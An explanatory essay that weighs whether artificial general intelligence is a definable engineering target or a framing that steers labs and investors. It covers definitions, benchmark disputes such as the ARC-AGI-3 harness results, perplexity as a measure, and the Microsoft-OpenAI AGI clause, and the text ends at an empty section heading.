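# Is artificial general intelligence an engineering goal, or a framing that steers AI labs and their investors?

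## What does it mean to call AGI a goal or a framing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ, sometimes by a lot. Several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, say they are building it, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made it the company's mission. In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI's leaders described AGI in two ways that are hard to reconcile. On 1 September, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the Sources podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. Two days later, Greg Brockman, the president, told reporters that people might come to see the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI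 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Some observers see AGI as a target that engineers can plan for, like a bridge or a vaccine. Others see it as a story that attracts money and staff and excuses haste. Many people hold both views, which are compatible because the first is about what engineers can plan to build and the second is about how the idea of AGI influences labs and investors.

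### Where the term came from

In about 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative, since narrow AI, which does one job, is real too. He asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel adds in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Goertzel was lukewarm about the new term, and in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) he recalled thinking that it lacked pizazz. The main alternative, "strong AI", had worse problems, because the philosopher John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", sounded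 like an insult to the people who had built a champion chess program.

The people who spread the term "AGI" meant it from the beginning as a near-term engineering goal, and also as a name that could unite a small, unfashionable group. Almost no money was at stake in either use. During the AI winter of the 1990s, a period of low funding and lower expectations, people who talked about building thinking machines got a reputation as cranks, Goertzel told the science journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) distinguished AGI work by its focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term".

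That changed when companies adopted the term. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology firms, dates the term's revival to the 2010s. Drawing on the journalist Brian Merchant's history, it says OpenAI and others first used "AGI" as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass people, and only later made it central to their marketing.

The most quoted company definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step. "Outperform" sets the bar above human ability, and "most" allows for some jobs the machine can't do better. The measure is work that somebody will pay for. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to this measure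 in Information Age because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the bar can move while the machine stays the same. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans this means and what the systems would be smarter at.

### Generality and level of ability

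Much of the confusion about whether AGI has arrived comes from conflating generality, the range of things a system can do, with level, how well it does them. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than any person but can do nothing else, so its level is superhuman and its generality is almost nil. By contrast, the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, would attempt a summary, a translation or a poem on request, but mostly did these badly. Musser takes both examples from a conversation with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Goertzel had made the same distinction years earlier and offered a formal definition of generality that separated it from degree of intelligence.

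Anyone who says that AGI is near, or here, therefore has to fix a point on both scales, breadth and level of performance. OpenAI's Charter roughly does this by requiring AGI to outperform people at most paid work. Without the requirement to outperform people, the date of arrival would be much earlier.

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made that argument in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They observed that older systems were narrow because engineers trained each one for a fixed set of tasks. MYCIN, in the 1970s, advised on bacterial infections, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. The language models of 2023 could do tasks that nobody had trained them for. The essay counted five respects in which these models were general: topics, tasks, kinds of data (images and sound as well as text), languages, and what it calls instructability, the capacity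 to pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the user's request. Instructability matters most to the argument because it extends the range of tasks beyond those in the training data to any that a person can describe.

The models also invented court cases and failed at simple sums. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied by comparing them to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. Today's machines far exceed ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but historians still count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it to do different things. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attributed other people's reluctance to speak of AGI to doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of intelligence, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. Some critics said that a true AGI must work in a particular way, such as by manipulating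 symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answered that a good enough test should settle the matter, however the system works inside.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), which placed the essay in a long line of premature announcements going back to Marvin Minsky's belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. That history is a fair reason for caution, but it is little help in judging a particular machine. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a better objection. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn more from less, without having to read the whole internet first. Measuring how many examples a system needs before it masters something new would easily turn this into a test of the kind Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept, even though they could call Bach's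 objection a demand about construction rather than performance. Goertzel tried Astra in September 2026 and found that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing Goertzel could not do alone, only faster. Astra had by then helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, as Axios reported, which is some evidence against that assessment. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues from philosophy, computer science and linguistics reached a verdict similar to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's in a commentary in Nature, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises.

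The case that AGI arrived in 2023 is strong on generality, but it helps the labs less than one might expect, because if AGI already existed then, it cannot be what OpenAI has been trying to build since. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also granted that the models of that year were not fully qualified lawyers or doctors even when they passed the exams, so those models fell well short of the Charter's standard. Since then, the labs have mostly pursued a higher level of ability, together with the autonomy to do long pieces of work unsupervised.

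Superintelligence, a level above AGI, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because, as Goertzel told Musser, the human level is an arbitrary point. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. As a result, two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

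One way the step between them might be short is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. The idea is as old as the field, since the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop hoped for machines that would improve themselves. The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, considers it arguably far more important than any declaration of AGI. OpenAI said that earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training of Astra, which was a first for the company. Supervising training is only one part of the process, and people still ran the process as a whole.

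### The engineering claim and the framing claim

The engineering claim is that AGI is a definite enough target, and near enough, for labs to plan and build towards. Both conditions are necessary. A crewed voyage to another star is a definite target, but it is too far off for any company to schedule. Engineers also can't start building "a better transport system" until someone says what would count as better, even if one may be achievable next year.

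The framing claim is that talk of AGI leads labs, investors and governments to act differently than they would have without it, whether or not AGI is near. This can be true even if nobody is lying. A founder who sincerely expects AGI in three years may raise more money because of that belief than a cynic would. The claim also doesn't depend much on the word "AGI". OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles gives more room to present-day concerns than its Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The framing claim would still hold if a lab dropped "AGI" and spoke of superintelligence to the same investors with the same effect.

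AGI can be an engineering goal, a framing that steers labs and investors, or both. AI Now describes a case of such steering from before the term "AGI" existed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme for general advances in AI, because it hoped for new weapons and feared Japanese dominance. The programme failed to meet its own goals. In the opposite case, which is easier to imagine than to find, a lab has a clear specification and sound reasons to expect success, and its backers would have funded the same work as ordinary software research.

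Many arguments about AGI therefore fail to support their conclusions. Evidence that AGI talk raises money is not evidence that AGI is far off, and a run of impressive models doesn't settle whether the talk has distorted anyone's decisions. The two claims are logically independent, but in practice they affect each other. Investors who expect AGI pay for chips and researchers, which may bring AGI closer. A prediction that helps make itself true is called a self-fulfilling expectation. Real progress, in turn, makes the talk more persuasive.

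### Who holds which view

Two claims, each true or false, give four positions.

OpenAI's Charter illustrates the view that AGI is both a goal and a framing. In it, the company commits to building AGI directly. It also worries that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a careful and well-intentioned project gets close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping, typically once the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That promise makes sense only if OpenAI expects the prospect of AGI to change how people behave. The Charter called the timeline uncertain, but by 2026 that caution had gone, and Brockman was telling Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models would take the company to AGI.

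Altman comes closest to making only the engineering claim. He said in the same September interview that AGI was close and that declaring it would have no significance. But he doesn't fit that position exactly, because a declaration may change nothing even though years of expectation have changed a great deal, and anyone who calls a term marketing admits that somebody markets with it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with Altman's description but told Information Age that the term was less meaningless to OpenAI, which had to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds.

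The framing claim alone has the most defenders, at least among critics of the industry. AI Now Institute researchers argue that presenting AGI as always about to arrive keeps investors funding ever larger models and gives governments a reason to support American firms and delay regulating them. Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, says that a machine that can do everything is a dream, not a technology. When Astra came out, the Spanish AI pioneer Ramón López de Mántaras told Science Media Centre Spain that talk of an AGI era was a marketing strategy to attract venture capital.

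These critics doubt that current AI is close to AGI. AI Now cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is a year and a half older than Astra and covered only one route to AGI, so it is weak support for the view that AGI is remote. But one can also call AGI a framing while thinking highly of current AI. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on jasmi.news, describes AGI as "more a worldview than technology" and a sign by which believers recognise one another, yet it also holds that AI matters a great deal and is already arriving unevenly. Its objection is that AGI is not clearly defined. Better models address AI Now's doubts about how near AGI is, but they don't address this objection, because progress doesn't show that people agree on what AGI is.

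Nobody prominent seems to hold that both claims are false. Siegler perhaps comes closest, doubting that AGI will arrive at a single moment and predicting that OpenAI's announcement of it would change nothing overnight. But Siegler also thinks the company uses the term to its advantage, which is a modest version of the framing claim. The position may be missing because someone who thought that AGI talk described nothing and affected nothing would have little reason to write about it.

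### What would count as evidence

The natural test of whether AGI is well defined is whether different judges who look at the same system reach the same verdict. A definition that passes is an operational definition, one that comes with a test. In September 2026, judges disagreed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a major partner of OpenAI, announced that AGI had arrived. Walsh expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. The ARC Prize Foundation, on whose benchmark Astra had scored very well, said that it was not claiming AGI, and Johnson thought that no definition was stable enough to judge by. This disagreement counts against the claim that AGI is an engineering goal, but less than it might seem. Engineers can work towards a goal that is not precisely defined if they can name the steps on the way and tell when they have completed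 one, so disagreement about those steps would weaken the claim more.

The best evidence that AGI is near would be dated forecasts that came true on time or early. Gains on paid work should count for more than gains on tests, because developers can tune a model to a test. Long plateaus, missed dates, and definitions that get easier to meet as the deadline approaches would count against it. The jasmi.news essay records complaints about definitions getting easier, along with a general drift towards practical, measurable ones. That drift is suspicious only where the definition also gets easier to meet, because a lab that learns what it is building would also make its definition more measurable.

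The framing claim is harder to test, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Decisions that are hard to explain without the expectation of AGI support it, such as investment far beyond what foreseeable product sales would justify, contract terms that depend on AGI's arrival, or safety work that a lab cuts short because a rival might reach AGI first. The claim is weaker if firms that never mention AGI make the same decisions, if spending follows paying customers, or if nothing changes when executives stop using the idea. Speeches are poor evidence either way, since people often give grand reasons for what they would have done anyway. Heavy spending on data centres, which both camps cite, doesn't settle the question by itself, because it is consistent both with a lab that has sound technical grounds for expecting AGI and with one that has merely persuaded its investors.

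## Is AGI specified well enough to build towards?

In 1919 the hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 to the first aviator to fly non-stop between New York and Paris. This was an unusually clear engineering target. It specified what the aircraft had to do, and builders could measure their progress in miles of range. When Charles Lindbergh landed outside Paris in 1927, there was no doubt that he had met it.

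A target for AGI would need a specification, a measure of progress and a test for completion. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which is a loose specification, and it offers no measure of progress or test for completion. Several groups have tried to improve on this.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind published its attempt to specify AGI in 2023. "Levels of AGI", by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues, proposes a grid that rates a system on generality and performance, meaning its level of ability. The scale resembles the levels of driving automation that carmakers use.

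The performance scale compares a system with people, and its lowest AGI level, "Emerging", requires little more than the ability of an unskilled person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list the higher thresholds. "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The other axis classifies systems as narrow or general, and a general system must also manage tasks such as learning a new skill. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is Virtuoso but narrow. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the grid that rates Apple's Siri as Competent but narrow. The chatbots of about 2024 were general but only Emerging, and no general system was rated higher.

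The grid lets people who disagree about the word "AGI" agree about where a system stands, but the rating depends on which tasks somebody chooses. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 has done so on most of them and counts as Competent AGI. If 50 tasks that it does badly are added, it passes only 60 out of 150, or 40 percent, and falls back to Emerging, although the system hasn't changed. A percentile also requires a sample of skilled adults who have done the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google paper that builds on the grid, says that existing tests still did not cover the breadth of human cognition or compare machines reliably with people.

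*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected to the generality axis because it has only two values. They proposed five, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. The objection matters to builders because the grid might show no progress even if a team extended its system from ten kinds of task to several hundred.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further and proposed a numerical score for AGI. Their standard is the range and skill of a well-educated adult. To specify that range, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over about a century by finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. They weighted each ability at 10 percent to reward breadth, with a total of 100 percent meaning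 AGI, and scored two OpenAI models.

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that old habits do not solve | 0 | 7 |
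| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

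The most useful result in the table is that both models scored zero for memory storage, because a lab can use it to decide where to work. Neither model could reliably take in something new and keep it, and a model with perfect scores in the other nine domains would still score only 90. The newest model in the table is GPT-5, which OpenAI released a year before GPT-6 Astra, so the scores provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

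The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is the closest thing AGI has to an engineering specification. Its ten domains come from a theory older than the dispute, so nobody can quietly drop an inconvenient one after seeing a model's results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates it highly for that, but also finds it ambiguous, because it leaves out autonomy and does not state whether an ability counts if a person has to prompt for it. That could determine whether a system qualifies under the Charter, which asks for "highly autonomous" systems. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately exclude economic value. They measure a system's cognitive abilities against those of one educated adult, and do not claim that a high score predicts which jobs a machine could take over. A model could in principle score 100 percent and still not meet the Charter's definition, or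 meet it while failing a few of their memory tests.

Their average has drawn criticism too. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 percent for speed and zero for memory storage. It still gets nine points for speed despite having no memory, and Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average with a measure that accounts for how evenly a system performs.

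GPT-5's overall score depends on how its ten scores are averaged. On the same tests, it gets 57 percent with an arithmetic mean and zero with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Zero is surely too harsh, since people with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation. But 57 percent doesn't measure how far GPT-5 is from AGI, because the remaining 43 points may be far harder or far easier to earn than the first 57.

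### One model under three definitions

Verdicts on whether GPT-4 counts as AGI differ widely. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted the leading models of 2023 as AGI because of their breadth. DeepMind's grid classes such a model as general, but at the lowest level of AGI, because it was not yet as good as the median skilled adult at most tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 an AGI score of 27 percent, with zeros in four of the ten domains.

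All of these judges could accept that GPT-4 wrote passable essays in many languages and forgot its users between conversations. They differ over what to count, and an engineering team would do different work depending on which definition it chose. A lab that adopted Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition would have reached its goal in 2023. One that followed the grid would train its model on professional work until it matched the median practitioner, then the top tenth. A lab that followed Hendrycks and colleagues would probably drop some of that training and build a memory, because that could add ten points to its model's score.

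A company that says it is "building AGI" has told its engineers very little about what to build. In practice they work towards something more specific, usually a benchmark, and in the summer of 2026 one benchmark with "AGI" in its name led to a dispute.

### ARC-AGI-3

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC series of puzzles to test reasoning on problems that a system has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is close to Joscha Bach's demand that a system learn more from less. On this view, a machine that has mastered a thousand tasks through extensive practice may be less intelligent than one that learns a new game in five minutes.

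ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted moves. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number that people needed on their first try. A system gets 100 percent if it finishes every level of every game, taking no more actions on each than the human baseline.

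At launch, the best verified score on the "semi-private" games, which the foundation holds back, was 0.51 percent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 percent. Several teams then showed that they could get very large gains by changing only the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers, which tools it can use and how it receives information. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. They reported 99 percent on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed a more modest gain to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condensing long histories.

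On 21 August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its general-purpose agent software had raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public set from a baseline of 30 percent to 100 percent, over 183 levels in 25 games. Chollet replied that the public set does not count.

He had good reason, because anybody can study the public games while writing the software, so a high score may reflect what the programmers learned about those games. Even without special software, Sol had scored 13.33 percent on the public set, nearly twice its result on the semi-private one. Zeng and colleagues had also rerun their lower-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score, which is reasonable when exploring what a system can do but makes the result a poor test of it.

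Two weeks later, on 3 September, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model's results on the semi-private games. With the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7 percent. With OpenAI's own harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9 percent and cost about $7,000 less to run. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that with OpenAI's harness Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none. She adds that the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8, used scores from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still about an eightfold improvement.

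Chollet was right that the August scores proved little, but the larger claim behind them, that memory and software can make an enormous difference, held up on games the public had not seen. Whether the higher score counts as Astra's depends on whether one thinks the model is taking the test alone or together with its memory and software. A person playing a new game also remembers the previous ten minutes, and it seems odd to deny a machine this for a fair comparison. But a common harness is the only way to compare models from different companies. The memory score in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition has the same difficulty, since Reynolds regards long context windows and external retrieval as ways of faking persistence.

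*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with a harness of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 thus had everything Orteig's prize had, including a finish line, which a system crossed within nine months. But crossing it did not mean reaching AGI. ARC Prize uses the series to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and releases a new version as AI advances. Chollet's rule is that AGI will be here when nobody can invent a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. This is a fair rule but a strange one to build towards, because finding such a test shows that AGI has not arrived, while failing to find one this year leaves open whether somebody will next year.

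### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a quite different yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text.

A passage of four words is enough to show how it works. Before each word the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and what counts is the probability it gave to the word that did come. Suppose a weak model gave the four actual words 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, the fourth root of the product is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average the model did as well as somebody picking at random from four equally likely words. A better model, which gave each of the four words a probability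 of 1/2, would have a perplexity of 2. The figure that researchers call pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. With logarithms to base 2 it comes to two bits per word for the weak model and one bit for the better one, and a computer could use the models' predictions to store the passage in eight bits or four. This is why Pachocki describes the whole business as training a better compressor. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

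Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks went out of date. It falls in small, regular steps, and a lab can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pachocki wanted labs to base common limits on pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), agreeing about the forecasting but objecting to much of the rest. His main objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, support this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902,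 yet scored 127 and 149 on the capability index Anthropic used. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, with a loss of about 0.876, but scored 137, well behind o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objected that labs can shift the measured loss by changing how they arrange training or format the evaluation, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each lab measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two labs' loss curves but not their levels.

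In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses in models whose weights anyone can download. Among those that reason step by step, ability at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best models' ability overall, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75. If that also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov does not assume, perplexity misses roughly half of recent progress.

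Even a perfect version of the measure could track progress without showing how much remained before AGI. No value of perplexity corresponds to AGI, and neither Pachocki nor Kaplan suggests one.

### Objections to the goal itself

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption, common to all these attempts, that AGI is worth specifying. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they describe six traps in setting research goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

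Some of the traps concern vagueness. An "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and assume they share a goal, as when journalists repeat a claim about AGI without asking whose definition it rests on. "Supercharging bad science" occurs when researchers test ideas they have not clearly defined. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, for example, a claim that a model had shown "imagination" because it could link particular objects to a wider visual scene. "Generality debt" means using a system's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. They count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including variety of tasks and variety of data. They also cite an engineering complaint that nobody can test a product under standard operating conditions if its maker advertises it for every condition.

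The other traps are about who chooses the goal, and why. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. Their example is the attempt by Legg and others to define a "universal intelligence". In a "goal lottery", a goal is chosen because of money or luck rather than merit. Their examples include the Charter's economic definition and the pursuit of benchmark records. They suspected that even the ARC tests would become another such pursuit, and what happened in the summer of 2026 somewhat supports this. "Normalized exclusion" means shutting people out of the choice. For instance, even the best research universities have a fraction of the computing power of the large companies, which gives the companies an advantage in setting the field's direction.

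Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that most of these faults are common in AI research that never mentions AGI. They argue that AGI aggravates them, and they offer examples and plausible reasoning, but little evidence of how much better the field would be without the word. Their point about vagueness is the strongest, because readers can check it against the definitions. They also consider whether researchers should keep the goal and define it better, and they grant that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps. But they still prefer many specific goals to a single one, and they think the words "general" and "intelligence" will keep feeding hype however researchers define them. That prediction is hard to dismiss after September 2026, when people around the world cited a benchmark score as evidence of AGI, contrary to the stated view of those who ran the benchmark.

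Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see when it worked and it had an immediate effect on the world. They argue that AGI has neither property. If we define AGI by its economic effects, we can recognise it only in hindsight, after businesses have spent years or decades adopting it. Under a definition based on what a machine can do, reaching AGI would give firms and governments no guidance on how to act.

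If nobody can tell when the work is complete, that is a serious problem for an engineering target, but delayed effects are not. Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic was a good target even though transatlantic airline service did not immediately follow. The delay does count against the view that everything will change on the day AGI arrives.

### Loose goals and narrower targets

A good reply is that other fields have made progress towards goals they could not define. Orville Wright and the Smithsonian Institution disputed until 1942 whether Samuel Langley's rival machine had been the first aeroplane capable of flight. Aircraft improved enormously in the meantime because designers were measuring lift, speed and range, which they could do without settling the dispute. Similarly, AI researchers can see that a model proves more theorems than the last one without agreeing on what AGI is.

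The reply shows that engineers can use measurements to improve AI without a definition of AGI, but this hardly supports the claim that they are building towards AGI. AI's own history is also less encouraging than aviation's. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall that the industry once committed fully to expert systems, programs that apply rules written by people, while the field neglected for decades the neural networks that later succeeded. The goal was too loose for anyone to tell from it that the favoured route was the wrong one.

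Labs have begun to name narrower targets, the most important of which is an automated AI researcher. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki described the researcher as a system that could deliver larger research projects by itself. This target is much better specified than AGI because it has dates and covers one job, which OpenAI already employs people to do. It leaves out law, medicine and everything else on which the definitions of AGI disagree.

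Progress towards AGI is hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure even as they grow. One likely reason is that testing a model on a month-long task requires people to spend a month on the same task for comparison.

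The labs could instead measure AI's role in their own research, in at least two ways. Lorica intends to track how much of model development AI does. Anthropic plans to track how much AI speeds up the research, according to oaoage. These measures can differ greatly. Even if AI did 80 percent of the work instantly, research would go only five times as fast if people took as long as before on the remaining 20 percent. At 95 percent, it would go twenty times as fast. A lab could truthfully announce that AI does nearly all of its research and still be far from research that runs without people.

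The target date for the "intern" has now passed, and people outside OpenAI have no agreed way to tell whether the company met it. Some interns fetch data and others write the paper, and neither Altman nor Pachocki supplied a test that an outsider could apply. A lab could fix this fairly easily. It could give an AI system and a team of its own researchers the same open problem, the same computers and three months, keep people away from the system, and ask outside experts to judge the results without knowing which was which. The automated researcher is definite enough for a lab to build towards, and it could become definite enough for others to check. AGI is further from both, because people would first have to agree on which abilities to test.

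## What happens when a contract or a law has to define AGI?

OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree on a definition of AGI in 2019 because they were about to sign a contract that relied on one. The terms that became known as the AGI clause made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and later some of OpenAI's payments, depend on the arrival of AGI. The companies revised these terms several times before dropping them in April 2026.

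### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. Brockman wrote in OpenAI's announcement (2019) that building a product was the obvious way to cover costs but would change the company's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI did not have to license any particular technology and would refuse any licence that went against its mission.

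The contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's Charter does. Brockman's announcement had described a more capable system, one that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, and so combine the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A machine that did most office jobs slightly better than the people who hold them might satisfy the contract without meeting Brockman's description. The lower bar favoured OpenAI, because Microsoft's licence ended at AGI.

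Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* says the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of the new capabilities, but adds that the board could also declare AGI to leave the contract, or threaten to do so as leverage. OpenAI therefore had a large interest in the decision, and the definition included no test that Microsoft could have used to contest it.

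Microsoft may have expected AGI to be decades away, in which case giving up rights to it would have seemed a small concession. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote in an email that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes the email, which came out at the trial.

### The $100 billion definition

By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, and the clause put much more at risk. The companies signed a new agreement that year, and the technology news site The Information reported its terms in December 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under those terms, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. OpenAI had capped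 its investors' returns, and that maximum came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

OpenAI kept the power to declare AGI, but it could not properly use it until its technology was capable of paying its early investors the full $100 billion they were jointly entitled to. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of a $92 billion return on its early investments. That was one company's target and not the shared entitlement, but the threshold evidently came from what OpenAI owed its investors rather than from a theory of intelligence.

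Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. If two labs had equally good models that could do most office work, price competition might keep both from earning $100 billion, while a lab with no competitors could earn that much with a weaker model. Profit works better as a contract term because accountants can measure it. But the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate profits, which requires a forecast, and companies can dispute forecasts. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

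### The expert panel

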